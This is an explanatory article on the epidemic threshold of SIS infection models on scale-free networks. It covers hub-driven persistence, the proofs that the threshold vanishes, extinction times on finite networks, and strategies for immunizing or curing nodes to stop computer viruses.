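How easily an infection grows from a few cases depends on the matrix's largest eigenvalue, Λ. If every node starts with a score of 1, and each round its score becomes the sum of its neighbours' scores, then over many rounds the scores grow by an average factor of Λ per round. If every node has six links, for example, Λ is 6. A rare infection grows if λΛ is above 1, so the estimated threshold is 1/Λ.

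Wang and colleagues proposed this threshold in *Epidemic Spreading in Real Networks* (2003), and Chakrabarti and colleagues published a longer version of the paper in 2008. The threshold includes the earlier formulas as special cases. It equals 1/k when all nodes have degree k. Averaging the matrix over all the ways of reshuffling the links changes its largest eigenvalue to ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩, which gives the 2001 formula.

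The new equation still treats the states of neighbouring nodes as independent, so its threshold, 1/Λ, is only a lower bound on the true threshold. Huang and Durrett (2018), in *The Contact Process on Random Graphs and Galton-Watson Trees*, point out that 1/Λ is the exact threshold for a simpler process, in which a node can hold several infections at once. That process spreads more easily than SIS, so an SIS infection certainly dies out quickly below 1/Λ, but it may or may not last above it. On an infinite chain of nodes, each with two neighbours, 1/Λ is 0.5 but the true threshold is well above that.

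### One hub and its neighbours

The simplest network with a hub is a star, in which k nodes link only to a central hub. In the scoring procedure, the hub's score passes to each neighbour in one round, and all k copies return to the hub in the next. Two rounds therefore multiply the scores by k, so Λ is √k and the estimated threshold is 1/√k, or 0.01 for a hub with 10,000 neighbours.

The same threshold follows from counting infections. Suppose λ is 0.02 and the hub has just caught the infection. It stays infected for one average infection time and infects about 200 of its 10,000 neighbours before recovering. Each of the 200 has about a 2% chance of reinfecting the hub before it recovers, so together they would reinfect the hub about four times, and one reinfection is enough to continue the cycle. In general, the hub infects λk neighbours, each of which reinfects it with a probability of about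 λ, so the cycle sustains itself if λ²k is above 1.

*Thresholds for epidemic spreading in networks* solves the equations for the star. With these numbers, the hub is infected 75% of the time, and about 1.5% of its neighbours are infected at any moment.

These equations ignore chance, which eventually clears the infection from any star. Cota, Mata and Ferreira (2018), in *Robustness and fragility of the susceptible-infected-susceptible epidemic models on complex networks*, estimate the average survival time at about 2e^(λ²k) infection times. For the hub with 10,000 neighbours, this is about 5 infection times at λ = 0.01, 110 at 0.02 and 16,000 at 0.03. So survival time starts to rise steeply around λ = 1/√k, but there is no sharp boundary. Huang and Durrett proved that when λ is close to 1/√k, the infection lasts only for a time roughly proportional to the logarithm of k. For larger λ, their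 bounds put the exponent between about λ²k/2 and λ²k.

### Fixed power-law networks

Claudio Castellano and Pastor-Satorras applied the eigenvalue threshold to power-law networks in *Thresholds for epidemic spreading in networks*. Earlier mathematical work had shown that Λ in such networks is roughly the larger of two quantities, ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩ and the square root of the largest degree, k_max. Which is larger depends on γ:

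| Exponent γ | 2001 formula | Eigenvalue formula |
|---|---|---|
| between 2 and 2.5 | ⟨k⟩/⟨k²⟩, which goes to zero | about the same |
| between 2.5 and 3 | ⟨k⟩/⟨k²⟩, which goes to zero | about 1/√k_max, which goes to zero faster |
| above 3 | stays above zero | about 1/√k_max, which goes to zero |

The change comes at γ = 2.5 because ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩ grows as k_max to the power 3 − γ, which is faster than the square root of k_max only when γ is below 2.5. In that range, the 2001 formula and the eigenvalue formula agree. At γ = 3, both estimates of the threshold go to zero as the network grows, but the eigenvalue estimate falls faster. With an average degree of 6 and a million nodes, the largest hub has around 3,000 links, so the eigenvalue formula gives about 0.018, compared with 0.048 from the 2001 formula. With a billion nodes, the figures are 0.003 and 0.032.

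The surprising case is γ above 3, where the mean squared degree is finite and the 2001 theory predicts an ordinary threshold. Castellano and Pastor-Satorras simulated networks with γ = 3.5 at spreading rates below that predicted threshold, which was about 0.138. While the largest hub had fewer than 1/λ² links, the number of infected nodes was about the same as on an isolated star of that size. With a larger hub, the number grew in proportion to the whole network. They concluded that the hub was acting as a permanent source that infected everything else, and that the SIS threshold vanishes on any fixed network whose largest degree grows without limit. (In the SIR model, where a hub can be infected only once, the threshold remained.)

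They also thought the result had limited relevance to human disease, because people's contacts change quickly and the reshuffled model may describe them better. Its relevance to computers depends on whether links last long enough for a neighbour to pass an infection back.

### Does the infection stay around the hubs?

Two groups of physicists agreed that hubs could sustain an infection at low spreading rates, but doubted that it would become an epidemic that reached a fixed share of a large network if γ was above 3.

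In *Localization and spreading of diseases in complex networks* (2012), Goltsev, Dorogovtsev and colleagues calculated where the infected nodes would be at spreading rates just above 1/Λ. In large random networks with γ above 2.5, they were mostly the largest hub and its neighbours. In one computer-generated network with 100,000 nodes, a γ of 4 and a largest hub with 323 links, Λ was 18.5, so the estimated threshold was 0.054. At a spreading rate 10% higher, their formula gives only about 17 infected nodes. The infection would become widespread at a rate of about 0.065, much closer to the 2001 formula's threshold of 0.071.

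In real networks, something other than a single hub can sustain an infection. Goltsev and colleagues analysed a map of 192,244 internet routers in which γ was 2.7 and the best-connected router had 1,071 links. That router alone would give a Λ of about 33, but the actual value was 109.5, so a densely linked group of routers must have mattered more than any single hub. This Λ gives a threshold of 0.009, about a third of what the 2001 formula gives. A very strong link can have the same effect as a hub. In a network of physicists weighted by how closely they collaborated, the infection centred on two people with only 37 and 28 co-authors, whose link was 67 times as strong as the average.

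Goltsev's group did not allow for the possibility that a hub and all its neighbours might recover by chance. Lee, Shim and Noh (2012), in *Epidemic Threshold of Susceptible-Infected-Susceptible Model on Complex Networks*, argued that every hub eventually recovers while all its neighbours are healthy, and then stays healthy unless the infection arrives from elsewhere. If the hubs are isolated from one another, the infection dies out around them one by one. It lasts longest around the largest hubs, so prevalence falls to zero extremely slowly. Physicists call this slow decline a Griffiths phase.

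On this view, persistence depends on whether the hubs link directly to each other. They do when γ is below 3. In a very large random network with γ = 2.5 and a smallest degree of 2, a node with at least 1,000 links has on average about 130 neighbours that also have at least 1,000. With γ = 3.5 and a smallest degree of 3, the average is about 0.3, so most hubs have no hub next to them. Lee and colleagues also simulated a network with a γ of about 3.6, designed so that its hubs move further apart as it grows. They found a threshold of about 0.65, although the eigenvalue formula predicts zero.

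Boguñá, Castellano and Pastor-Satorras (2013), in *Nature of the epidemic threshold for the susceptible-infected-susceptible dynamics in networks*, replied that hubs can reinfect each other through chains of ordinary nodes. Each extra link multiplies the rate of reinfection by λ/(1 + λ). At λ = 0.05, an infected hub reaches another hub three links away about once in 8,800 infection times. This is too slow for a hub with 2,000 links, which stays infected for only about 300 infection times. But a hub with 10,000 links stays infected for over 100 billion infection times, long enough to reinfect the other hub millions of times.

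Infections persist more easily in most large random networks because their survival time around the largest hubs grows faster than the time they need to reach another hub. The distance between nodes grows only with the logarithm of the network's size, so the time needed to reach another hub grows as a power of the size. The survival time around the largest hubs grows exponentially with their degree. Boguñá and colleagues concluded that the threshold vanishes if the degree distribution falls more slowly than an exponential, which includes every power law. The artificial network was an exception because its distances grew faster than the degrees of its hubs. In their simulations of random networks with γ = 3.5 and γ = 4, the threshold kept falling as the networks grew.

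Lee, Shim and Noh (2013) disputed this in *Comment on "Nature of the Epidemic Threshold for the Susceptible-Infected-Susceptible Dynamics"*. They argued that reinfection over long distances sustains the infection only around hubs whose degree exceeds some multiple of the logarithm of the network's size. As the network grows, these hubs and the infected nodes around them make up an ever smaller share of it, so the infection might last but would not occupy a fixed share of the nodes. They also objected that the simulations had counted every node that was ever infected, rather than those infected at one time.

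### The proofs

Mathematicians had already answered this objection four years earlier. Chatterjee and Durrett (2009), in *Contact processes on random graphs with power law degree distributions*, considered random networks with any γ above 3 in which every node has at least three links. Suppose that all n nodes start infected. They proved that for any λ above zero, the infected share stays above some positive level for at least exp(n^(1−δ)) infection times, where δ can be as small as one likes. The probability of this approaches 1 as the network grows. (Berger and colleagues had earlier proved that the threshold is zero on networks grown by a version of the Barabási–Albert rule.)

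Their proof uses the same mechanism of mutual reinfection. They call a hub of degree k "lit" if at least λk/10 of its neighbours are infected. A lit hub stays lit for a time that grows exponentially with k. Any two hubs are at most a few multiples of log n links apart, so a lit hub has time to relight another through an enormous number of attempts, even though each one will probably fail. Hubs therefore relight faster than they go out, and more than three quarters of them stay lit. Finally, they show that infections starting from a fixed share of ordinary nodes reach these hubs, which implies that a fixed share of nodes is infected at any time.

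The 2013 comment wrongly used the distance between typical pairs of hubs, which grows with the network, when a hub needs only one other hub nearby. In *Cumulative Merging Percolation and the epidemic transition of the Susceptible-Infected-Susceptible model*, Castellano and Pastor-Satorras (2019) calculated the distance from a node to the nearest node with at least as many links. They found that in a large network this distance depends on the node's degree but not on the network's size. With γ = 3.5 and a minimum degree of 3, a hub with 10,000 links typically has another at least as large about three links away.

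The dispute continued partly because the 2009 theorem proved survival only for a time slightly shorter than e^(cn), where c is a constant, and physicists took e^(cn) as the standard for a true endemic state. The review by Pastor-Satorras and colleagues therefore still allowed that the infection might be long-lived without being endemic. Mountford and colleagues later proved survival for e^(cn). Yet Cai, Wu and colleagues (2016) still derived a positive threshold for γ above 3 in *Solving the Dynamic Correlation Problem of the Susceptible-Infected-Susceptible Model on Networks*. Their method accounts for the higher chance of infection among an infected node's neighbours, but not for reinfection between distant hubs.

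For γ above 3, Mountford and colleagues proved that prevalence at low spreading rates λ is proportional to λ^(2γ−3), apart from a logarithmic factor. Only hubs with more than about 1/λ² links can sustain the infection, and a hub with k links keeps about λk of its neighbours infected. Adding up the infected neighbours of all such hubs gives the exponent. With γ = 3.5, halving λ cuts prevalence by a factor of about 16.

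*Survival and extinction of epidemics on random graphs with general degrees* (Bhamidi, Nam and colleagues, 2019) establishes exactly which degree distributions have a threshold, for random networks with a finite mean squared degree in which a fixed share of the nodes belong to a single connected component. There is a threshold only if the distribution has an exponential tail, meaning that the share of nodes with more than k links falls at least as fast as e^(−ck) for some positive constant c. The infection then dies out fairly quickly when λ is small enough. If the tail is heavier, the infection survives for a time exponential in n, however small λ is.

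If the degree distribution has an exponential tail, hubs of degree k are so rare that the distance from one to the next grows in proportion to k. The infection's survival time around a hub and the time it needs to reach another hub then both grow exponentially with k, and at low spreading rates the infection dies out before it reaches the next hub. With a heavier tail, the distance grows more slowly than k, so the infection around hubs above a certain size always survives long enough to reach another.

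The theorem also shows that the 2010 claim was too broad. In a network with randomly placed links and a bell-shaped degree distribution, the largest degree grows very slowly but without limit, and the eigenvalue estimate goes to zero. The true threshold stays above zero because the distribution has an exponential tail.

Huang and Durrett studied how fast the threshold falls in networks where it vanishes. For power laws with γ above 3, they proved it falls roughly as n^(−1/(2(γ−1))), as the eigenvalue formula predicts. For distributions between a power law and an exponential, they believe it falls more slowly than the formula predicts, but they have proved only one of the two bounds needed.

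### Networks of realistic size

These theorems describe what happens as n goes to infinity, and simulations repeatedly gave different results. The threshold fell as networks grew, but more slowly than 1/√k_max. Castellano and Pastor-Satorras (2019) explained the difference by working out how clusters of hubs merge. In an extremely large network, isolated hubs reinfect each other over long distances, as in the proofs. In smaller networks, the process has to start from groups of directly linked hubs, which requires a higher spreading rate.

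The threshold in these smaller networks falls roughly as k_max to the power −1/(2(γ − 2)). For γ = 3.5, a hundredfold rise in the largest degree, which requires a network 100,000 times as large, lowers the threshold by a factor of about 4.6 instead of 10. The formula agreed well with simulations of networks of up to 100 million nodes. The behaviour the theorems describe should appear only in networks of far more than a billion nodes, so for γ above 3 the vanishing threshold has little bearing on any real network.

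The debate over whether the threshold goes to zero is settled, as Castellano and Pastor-Satorras say, but their account of finite networks is less certain. They assume that the infection becomes endemic exactly when the clusters of hubs join up, which nobody has proved, and one constant in their formula could be either 1 or 4. At spreading rates between 1/Λ and the actual threshold, they expect the slow decline that Lee and colleagues described, but simulations have not yet confirmed it. There is also no formula for prevalence at low spreading rates in networks of this size.

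The mechanism also depends on the exact rules of infection. Cota and colleagues tested two variants of SIS that have the same thresholds as the original in both mean-field theories. In one, a node with at least one infected neighbour catches the infection at rate λ, however many of its neighbours are infected. A recovered hub with 200 infected neighbours is no more exposed than if it had one, and the neighbours usually all recover before any of them reinfects it. In the other variant, an infected node infects all its neighbours at once, as an email worm might mail itself to a whole address book. Most of the time the hub recovers before this happens, and its neighbours then recover too.

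Under both variants, the survival time of an infected star grows very slowly with its size. In networks with γ = 3.5, the threshold stayed above zero, close to the value from the 2001 formula, but for γ below 3 it still went to zero. When γ was below 2.5, all three versions had almost the same threshold, and between 2.5 and 3 the two variants followed the 2001 formula. There the infection survived in the network's densely linked core without depending on any single hub.

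## How long an infection survives on a finite network

The threshold of a scale-free network reaches zero only when the network is infinitely large. Real networks are finite, so chance recoveries eventually end every SIS infection on them. On a finite network, the threshold separates infections that would end within months from those that would outlast the human species.

### Extinction time

Ganesh, Massoulié and Towsley note in *The Effect of Network Topology on the Spread of Epidemics* that on any finite network, the probability that an infection is still alive eventually falls exponentially with time. But the fall can be extremely slow. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani called the lifetime of an infection on a large enough network "virtually infinite" because it exceeds any period over which someone could observe it.

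The extinction time is the time until no node is infected. *Thresholds for epidemic spreading in networks* uses it to define the threshold of a finite network with N nodes. The average extinction time is roughly proportional to the logarithm of N below the threshold and grows exponentially with some power of N above it.

### Months or millions of years

Below the threshold, the number of infected nodes shrinks by a similar factor in each infection time, so a network twice as large needs only one more halving. Ganesh and colleagues proved that if λΛ is below 1, where Λ is the largest eigenvalue of the adjacency matrix, the average extinction time is at most

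(ln N + 1)/(1 − λΛ)

average infection times, even if every node is infected at the start.

No such simple formula covers all networks above the threshold, but there is one for a network in which every node links to every other. If R is the spreading rate divided by the threshold, Pastor-Satorras and colleagues give the average extinction time in a large network as

√(2π/N) × R/(R − 1)² × e^(N(ln R + 1/R − 1)).

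The table compares the two formulas, with time measured in average infection times. The middle column applies to any network with λΛ = 0.5, and the last to fully linked networks.

| Number of nodes | At half the threshold, at most | At twice the threshold, about |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 11,000 |
| 100 | 11 | 120 million |
| 1,000 | 16 | 10^83 |
| 1 billion | 43 | a number with over 80 million digits |

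If machines stay infected for ten days on average, a virus spreading at half the threshold rate would disappear from a billion infected machines in about 14 months. At twice the threshold rate, it would persist among only 100 machines for more than three million years.

The average could hide a few very long survivals, as the survey *Analysis and Control of Epidemics* (2015) points out, but Ganesh and colleagues also put an upper limit on the chance of a long survival. At half the threshold, with a billion nodes infected at the start, the chance that any infection remains after 60 infection times is below 1 in 10,000.

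The contrast is weaker close to the threshold. At 10% above it, an outbreak in a fully linked network of 1,000 nodes lasts roughly 700 infection times, or about 19 years if each node stays infected for ten days. With 10,000 nodes, it lasts about 4 × 10^19 infection times.

At a given spreading rate, an infection survives longest in a fully linked network, so these figures are too high for sparser ones. Mountford, Mourrat and colleagues proved in *Exponential extinction time of the contact process on finite graphs* (2012) that extinction time on random power-law networks grows exponentially with the number of nodes at any spreading rate. For networks grown by the Barabási–Albert rule, Can proved that an infection with a low spreading rate survives for at least e^(cλ²N/ln N) infection times, where c is a positive constant. Nobody has worked out a useful value for c, and the factor of λ² can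 make the exponent small, so we cannot use the theorem to estimate how long a weak infection would last on a network of a million machines.

Ordinary simulations are of limited use because they take far too long to reach an extinction. *Efficient weighted-ensemble network simulations of the SIS model of epidemics* (2024) describes a faster method that works for networks of 100,000 or more nodes. In its simulations, survival times differed considerably even among networks with the same size, average degree and variation in degree.

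Can also proved that the extinction time has an exponential distribution when the network is large. An infection that has lasted ten years therefore has the same expected remaining time as one that has lasted one year.

Chatterjee, Sivakoff and Wascher (2025), in *The effects of individual versus community-influenced isolation on SIS epidemic persistence*, proved that an infection survives for nearly exponential time on random power-law networks with γ above 3, even if recovered nodes become temporarily immune. The result applies at any spreading rate when every node starts infected. The same holds if infected nodes isolate themselves, however quickly they tend to do so. This is surprising because earlier work on similar models found that a single hub and its neighbours cannot sustain such an infection for nearly as long as they sustain an ordinary SIS infection. The proof relies on larger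 structures called stars of stars.

### The threshold of a finite network

The 2001 formula for the threshold, ⟨k⟩/⟨k²⟩, is above zero on every finite network because the mean squared degree, ⟨k²⟩, is finite. In 2002 Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani calculated the threshold for power-law networks in which no node has more than k_max links.

In the Barabási–Albert network, the mean degree is 2m and the mean squared degree is about 2m² ln(k_max/m). Dividing one by the other gives a threshold of 1/(m ln(k_max/m)). The largest hub in a network of N nodes has about m√N links, so the threshold is

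λ = 2/(m ln N).

With m = 3, this gives a threshold of 0.048 for a million nodes and 0.032 for a billion. Halving the threshold requires squaring the number of nodes, for example from a million to a trillion.

In one of the 2001 simulations, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani followed infections with λ = 0.065 on networks of 6,250, 12,500, 25,000 and 500,000 nodes, and compared their exponential decay with the Virus Bulletin data. By the formula, the thresholds of these networks are 0.076, 0.071, 0.066 and 0.051. Only the largest network's threshold is clearly below 0.065, so most of the decay curves came from infections that, according to the theory, should die out fairly quickly.

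For γ = 2.5 the threshold is

λ = 1/√(m × k_max),

where m is the smallest degree. If degrees run from 1 to 100, the threshold is 0.1, and if they run from 1 to 10,000, it is 0.01.

The number of nodes does not appear in this formula. Adding nodes with the same mix of degrees leaves both averages unchanged, so with a limit of 100 links per node the threshold is 0.1 whether the network has a hundred thousand nodes or ten billion. Size lowers the threshold only because larger networks usually have larger hubs.

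The largest degree also matters on networks with fixed links because the time a hub can sustain an infection grows exponentially with its degree. For a hub with 10,000 links at λ = 0.02, the estimate by Cota and colleagues, 2e^(λ²k), gives about 110 infection times. Adding a second hub of the same size, too far away for the two to reinfect each other, makes the infection last only about 1.5 times as long. Doubling the first hub's links instead makes it last about 55 times as long. A rougher formula from Boguñá and colleagues gives shorter times, but they also grow exponentially with degree.

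Two networks of the same size and exponent can have quite different thresholds, depending on the degree of their largest hubs. Castellano and Pastor-Satorras simulated networks with a million nodes, γ = 4.5 and λ = 0.1, and found that the share of infected nodes rose with the degree of the largest hub.

Pastor-Satorras and colleagues mention several practical limits on degree, including the time people have for contacts, the number of people who fit in one place, and Dunbar's number, a proposed limit of 100 to 200 on the relationships one person can maintain. Researchers have found a similar limit in communication through modern technology. A gradual limit can have nearly the same effect as a strict one. For γ = 2.5, the 2002 formula gives a threshold of 0.1 if no node has more than about 100 links, and 0.106 if the share of nodes falls off exponentially beyond that point.

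Hubs still lower the threshold when their degree is limited. With degrees from 1 to 100 and γ = 2.5, the average degree is 2.7. If every node had that many links, the threshold would be 0.37, nearly four times its value on the network with hubs.

An infection spreading at a rate just above a finite network's threshold may also be vulnerable to dying out by chance. In a network with a million nodes, a γ of 2.5 and a smallest degree of 2, the threshold is 0.005. At a spreading rate 10% higher, the 2002 formula for prevalence gives only about 80 infected nodes. If all nodes had the same degree, a spreading rate 10% above their threshold would keep about 90,000 infected. Chance recoveries can eliminate 80 infections much sooner than 90,000, so a network's size alone is a poor guide to how long an infection will last.

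### Most introductions fail

The extinction times given so far are for infections that are already widespread. An infection that starts on a single machine usually dies out early, even above the threshold.

In the SIS model, the chance that an infection starting at a given node is still alive at some later time equals the chance that this node would be infected at that time if every node had been infected at the start. This is because infection crosses each link equally easily in both directions, so a chain of infections is as likely to run from one node to another as the reverse. This property, called duality, relates an infection's chance of survival exactly to the prevalence. The proofs by Can and by Mountford and colleagues both use it.

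The chance that a single introduction takes hold, averaged over all starting nodes, therefore equals the prevalence at the plateau. If an established virus infects one machine in 1,000, 999 out of 1,000 introductions at randomly chosen machines fail. But with 3,000 independent introductions, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 95%.

The average conceals large differences between starting nodes. Berger, Borgs and colleagues, in *On the Spread of Viruses on the Internet*, gave the first rigorous analysis of the SIS model on networks grown by preferential attachment, the Barabási–Albert rule and its variants. They count an infection as an epidemic if it survives for a time that grows faster than any power of the network's size. For any λ above zero and a large enough network, they proved two results about an infection that starts at a random node:

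- For all but a share of nodes of order λ², the chance of an epidemic is λ raised to a power of about log(1/λ)/log log(1/λ), up to a constant factor in the exponent.
- Averaged over all nodes, the chance is λ raised to a constant power.

At low spreading rates the first chance is far smaller than the second, because its exponent keeps growing as λ falls.

The difference comes from the distance to a hub. To last, the infection has to reach a node with well over 1/λ² links, which can sustain it for a long time. At λ = 0.05 that means well over 400 links, and in a Barabási–Albert network with m = 3 only about 56 nodes in a million have more than 400. The infection crosses each link with probability λ/(1 + λ), or about 5%, so if the nearest sufficiently large hub is three links away, the chance of reaching it directly along a particular path is about 1 in 9,000. Berger and colleagues showed that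 the typical distance to such a hub is proportional to log(1/λ)/log log(1/λ), which is where the exponent comes from.

An infection that starts on such a hub will probably survive for a long time, but only about λ⁴ of the nodes in the Barabási–Albert network are such hubs, up to logarithmic factors. By duality, the average chance of long survival equals the prevalence that Can calculated, roughly λ³, so most infections that survive for a long time start next to a hub rather than on one.

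These theorems show that where an infection starts can matter more than a moderate change in its spreading rate. They leave the constants unspecified, however, so they don't give usable percentages for a particular network.

### Driving an infection extinct

An infection above the threshold will die out eventually, but that could take three million years. To remove it on a human timescale, people have to lower the spreading rate by protecting machines, removing links or curing infections faster.

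The spreading rate must be well below the threshold to ensure that an infection dies out quickly. With a billion infected machines and an average infection of ten days, the formula of Ganesh and colleagues limits the average extinction time to about 14 months if λΛ is 0.5, 6 years if it is 0.9, and 60 years if it is 0.99. Faster cures both lower the spreading rate and shorten each infection. Starting from λΛ = 1, halving the infection rate gives a limit of 14 months, while doubling the recovery rate gives a limit of 7 months.

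The effort must also continue until no machine is infected. Suppose it stops while 100 randomly located machines are still infected, and the spreading rate returns to a level at which one machine in 1,000 would be infected. Each of the 100 has about a 0.1% chance of restarting the epidemic, so the chance that the epidemic returns is about 10%. It is much higher if one of the 100 is a large hub.

All these calculations assume that every infected node recovers at the same average rate. If nobody ever cleans one infected machine, the infection never dies out, however low the spreading rate is elsewhere.

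Eradicating an infection means lowering its spreading rate far enough below the threshold, and keeping it there long enough, for the last infected node to recover within months or years.

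## What restores a threshold

People can eradicate an infection by pushing its spreading rate below the threshold, or by raising the threshold by changing the conditions that make it vanish. In the SIS model, no node becomes immune, hubs are no better protected than other nodes and recover no faster, and a hub transmits along all its links at the full rate. People can sometimes change each of these conditions.

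### Immunity after recovery

Under SIS rules, a recovered hub can catch the infection again from neighbours it infected. SIR rules prevent this reinfection, so the hub causes one large burst of infections and then no longer acts as a reservoir.

For γ above 3, the SIR model therefore keeps a threshold close to the mean-field value. *Thresholds for epidemic spreading in networks* tested this with γ = 4.5, where the mean-field value was 0.31 and the eigenvalue formula gave 0.06 to 0.11, depending on network size. The simulations agreed much better with 0.31, and the threshold did not fall as the networks grew. For γ of 3 or less, the threshold still goes to zero, because the hubs are so easily reached that infecting each of them once is enough for a large outbreak. The outbreak then burns out unless new vulnerable nodes keep joining the network.

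Temporary immunity is harder to analyse. Ferreira, Sander and Pastor-Satorras (2015), in *Collective versus hub activation of epidemic phases on networks*, compared how long an infection lasts around a hub with how long it takes to reach another hub. When a hub with k links recovers, about λk of its neighbours are infected. Their number shrinks while the hub is immune, and once it falls below about 1/λ, they will probably all recover without reinfecting the hub. This happens if the immunity lasts longer than about ln(λ²k) infection times. A tenfold increase in k extends that limit by only 2.3 infection times, so even a very large hub will eventually stay immune long enough for the infection around it to die out.

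With temporary immunity, survival time around a hub grows as a power of the hub's degree instead of exponentially. The exponent is the average length of an infection divided by the average length of immunity. If the two are equal, doubling the hub's links doubles the survival time. For a hub with 10,000 links and λ = 0.03, the formula gives a survival time of about 26 times the average length of an infection, compared with 16,000 times without immunity.

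Ferreira and colleagues concluded that even a little temporary immunity restores a threshold when γ is above 3, because the infection can then die out around one hub before it reaches another. When γ is below 3, the hubs are so close together that the infection still reaches the next one in time. The researchers also ran simulations on two real networks. On Gowalla, a social network with a γ of about 2.4, the threshold stayed near 0.006 however long immunity lasted. On a network of products that Amazon customers bought together, with a γ of about 3.5, longer immunity raised the threshold.

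For γ above 3, the physicists' conclusion conflicts with the later theorem of Chatterjee, Sivakoff and Wascher on temporary immunity. The proof uses stars of stars, which hold an infection for longer than the single hubs the physicists considered. Temporary immunity therefore raises the threshold on networks small enough to simulate, but the infection can still persist at any spreading rate if the network is large enough.

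The two variants of SIS that Cota and colleagues tested showed the same division at γ = 3. This suggests that the hub-driven persistence seen for γ above 3 may not occur in real epidemics, while the zero threshold for γ between 2 and 3 is robust.

Defenders can use immunity without knowing anything about the network. They need a fix that stays in place after a machine is cleaned, and a way to get owners to install it.

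### Protecting nodes in advance

Defenders can also make some nodes immune before the infection arrives. If they choose a share g of nodes at random, each link leads to an unprotected node with probability 1 − g. This has the same effect as reducing the spreading rate to λ(1 − g), so the infection dies out if g is above

1 − (threshold/λ).

A Barabási–Albert network with a million nodes and an average degree of 6 has a threshold of 0.048. A virus with λ = 0.25 would infect about 37% of the nodes. Random protection has to cover 1 − 0.048/0.25, or 81%, of the nodes to eradicate it. If every node had six links, 33% would be enough. The required share rises to 87% for a billion nodes and approaches 100% as the network grows.

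Protecting slightly too few nodes makes the virus rare but doesn't eradicate it. With 80% protected at random, the effective λ is 0.05, and the prevalence formula gives about 500 infected machines among the 200,000 unprotected ones. A fifth of the hubs remain unprotected, and one with 3,000 links still has about 600 unprotected neighbours.

Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani compared this with protecting the best-connected nodes first. In the same network, the average neighbour has about 21 links. If protected neighbours count as having none, this average has to fall below 1/λ, which is 4. Random protection lowers it in proportion to the number of nodes covered, but most of the total comes from a few hubs. If the best-connected nodes go first, the required share is approximately

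e^(−2/(mλ)),

where m is the smallest degree, here 3. This gives 7%, meaning every node with more than about 11 links. The simulations needed more, about 16%, or every node with more than about 7 links. Even so, defenders would have to protect only 160,000 machines rather than 810,000.

They also ran simulations on a real map of part of the internet, with 6,313 nodes and a γ of about 2.2. Protecting a quarter of the nodes at random cut prevalence by less than half, while protecting a very small share of the best-connected nodes eliminated the infection. In the email virus simulations in *Recoverable prevalence in growing scale-free networks and the effective immunization*, protecting hubs remained effective as new users kept joining.

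Protecting the hubs of the contact network is difficult because defenders must first identify them, and other people usually own them. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani thought that protecting the internet this way would require a global organisation to secure selected routers or domains, and they could not easily see how one would work. They compared ordinary antivirus use to random protection, because it depends on the goodwill of individual users and system managers, and argued that this explains why viruses survived despite good remedies. The comparison holds only if the people who run well-connected machines are no more careful than everyone else.

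#### Finding hubs without a map

Cohen, Havlin and ben-Avraham, in *Efficient Immunization Strategies for Computer Networks and Populations*, proposed a way to find hubs without a map of the network. Defenders pick a node at random, pick one of its neighbours at random, and protect that neighbour. This works because links lead disproportionately to hubs. In the imaginary network described earlier, hubs were 1% of the nodes, but a random link led to one 26% of the time.

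Cohen and colleagues calculated how many nodes must be protected to stop an infection that crosses every link it meets. For γ between 2 and 3, random protection would have to cover almost the whole network, while protecting acquaintances needs to cover only about 25%. Finding those acquaintances takes more enquiries than there are nodes to protect, because different nodes often name the same hub. At γ = 2.5, the method takes about 81 enquiries for every 100 nodes in the network, or about 40 if each node gives more than one name. Protecting only nodes that several others have named further reduces the share that must be protected.

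The table compares the methods on the million-node network, using the mean-field condition above for all figures. In the third row, defenders protect a share 1 − 1/(λk) of the nodes with k links wherever this is above zero, a strategy Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani also proposed. At λ = 0.25, this share is half for nodes with 8 links and 90% for those with 40.

| Which nodes to protect | Share needed at λ = 0.1 | Share needed at λ = 0.25 |
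|---|---|---|
| Random nodes | 52% | 81% |
| Random neighbours of random nodes | 4% | 27% |
| A share that rises with degree | 3% | 19% |
| Best-connected nodes first | 0.1% | 7% |

The third row shows that defenders don't need to find every hub. The advantage of finding hubs is greatest against weak infections, which depend on them most.

Pastor-Satorras and colleagues describe a related method that protects every node that a random walk through the network visits. It works as well as asking for acquaintances, because the walk also reaches nodes in proportion to their degree. In *Improving immunization strategies* (2007), Gallos, Liljeros and colleagues tested another method that uses only local information. They found it nearly as efficient as the best strategy based on a full map, both on three real social networks and on a scale-free model.

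All these local methods require nodes to name a neighbour truthfully, and the infection must be able to spread over the link between them. A list of email contacts would be little help against a worm that scans for vulnerable machines at random.

### Curing hubs faster

Sometimes defenders can clean a machine but cannot stop it from being reinfected. Dezső and Barabási, in *Halting viruses in scale-free networks*, asked whether cleaning hubs sooner would help in that case. They assumed that a node with k links is cured at a rate proportional to k^a, where a measures how strongly the effort favours hubs. With a = 0, all nodes recover at the same rate. With a = 0.5, a node with 100 times as many links recovers 10 times as fast. This allows for defenders who tend to find hubs first but sometimes miss one.

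For the Barabási–Albert network, mean-field theory gives a threshold of a × m^(a−1), which is above zero for any positive a. With m = 3, it is 0.11 for a = 0.25 and 0.29 for a = 0.5. These figures slightly overstate the policy's benefit, because λ is defined using the cure rate of a node with one link. Every node in this network has at least three links, so raising a speeds up all the cures. If the least-connected nodes recover at the normal rate instead, the threshold is a/m. For a = 0.5 that is 0.167, the same as if every node had six links.

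Simulations on 10,000 nodes matched the original formula. Policies that favoured hubs also needed fewer cures in total, because fewer nodes became infected.

The claim that any positive a restores a threshold depends on mean-field theory, which ignores reinfection by the same neighbours. If links are fixed, a hub that recovers at rate k^a infects about λk^(1−a) neighbours before it recovers, and each reinfects it with a probability of about λ. The cycle sustains itself if λ²k^(1−a) is above 1, which a large enough hub always satisfies unless a is at least 1. A value of a below 1 still helps on a network of realistic size, because a hub needs more links to sustain the infection. At λ = 0.1, it needs about 100 links when a is 0 and about 10,000 when a is 0.5.

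Defenders need some sign of which infected machines are well connected, such as how much traffic each one sends. They also have to keep cleaning machines until the infection is extinct, because cleaned machines can be reinfected.

### Limiting how fast hubs infect others

The vanishing threshold also depends on hubs infecting others at the full rate along every link. If each infected node instead divides a fixed total infection rate λ equally among its k links, it causes at most λ new infections on average, so the infection dies out on any network if λ is below 1. Ferreira and colleagues note that this model has a finite threshold on scale-free networks, and that infection around a hub lasts only a short time, however large the hub.

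Many real limits are weaker than this. A busy person may meet more people than a quiet one but spend less time with each. In *Degree-penalized contact processes* (2023), Bartha, Komjáthy and Valesin worked out how strong such a limit must be to restore a threshold. In one version of their model, the infection rate along a link is λ divided by (kk′)^p, where k and k′ are the degrees of the two nodes and p is the strength of the penalty.

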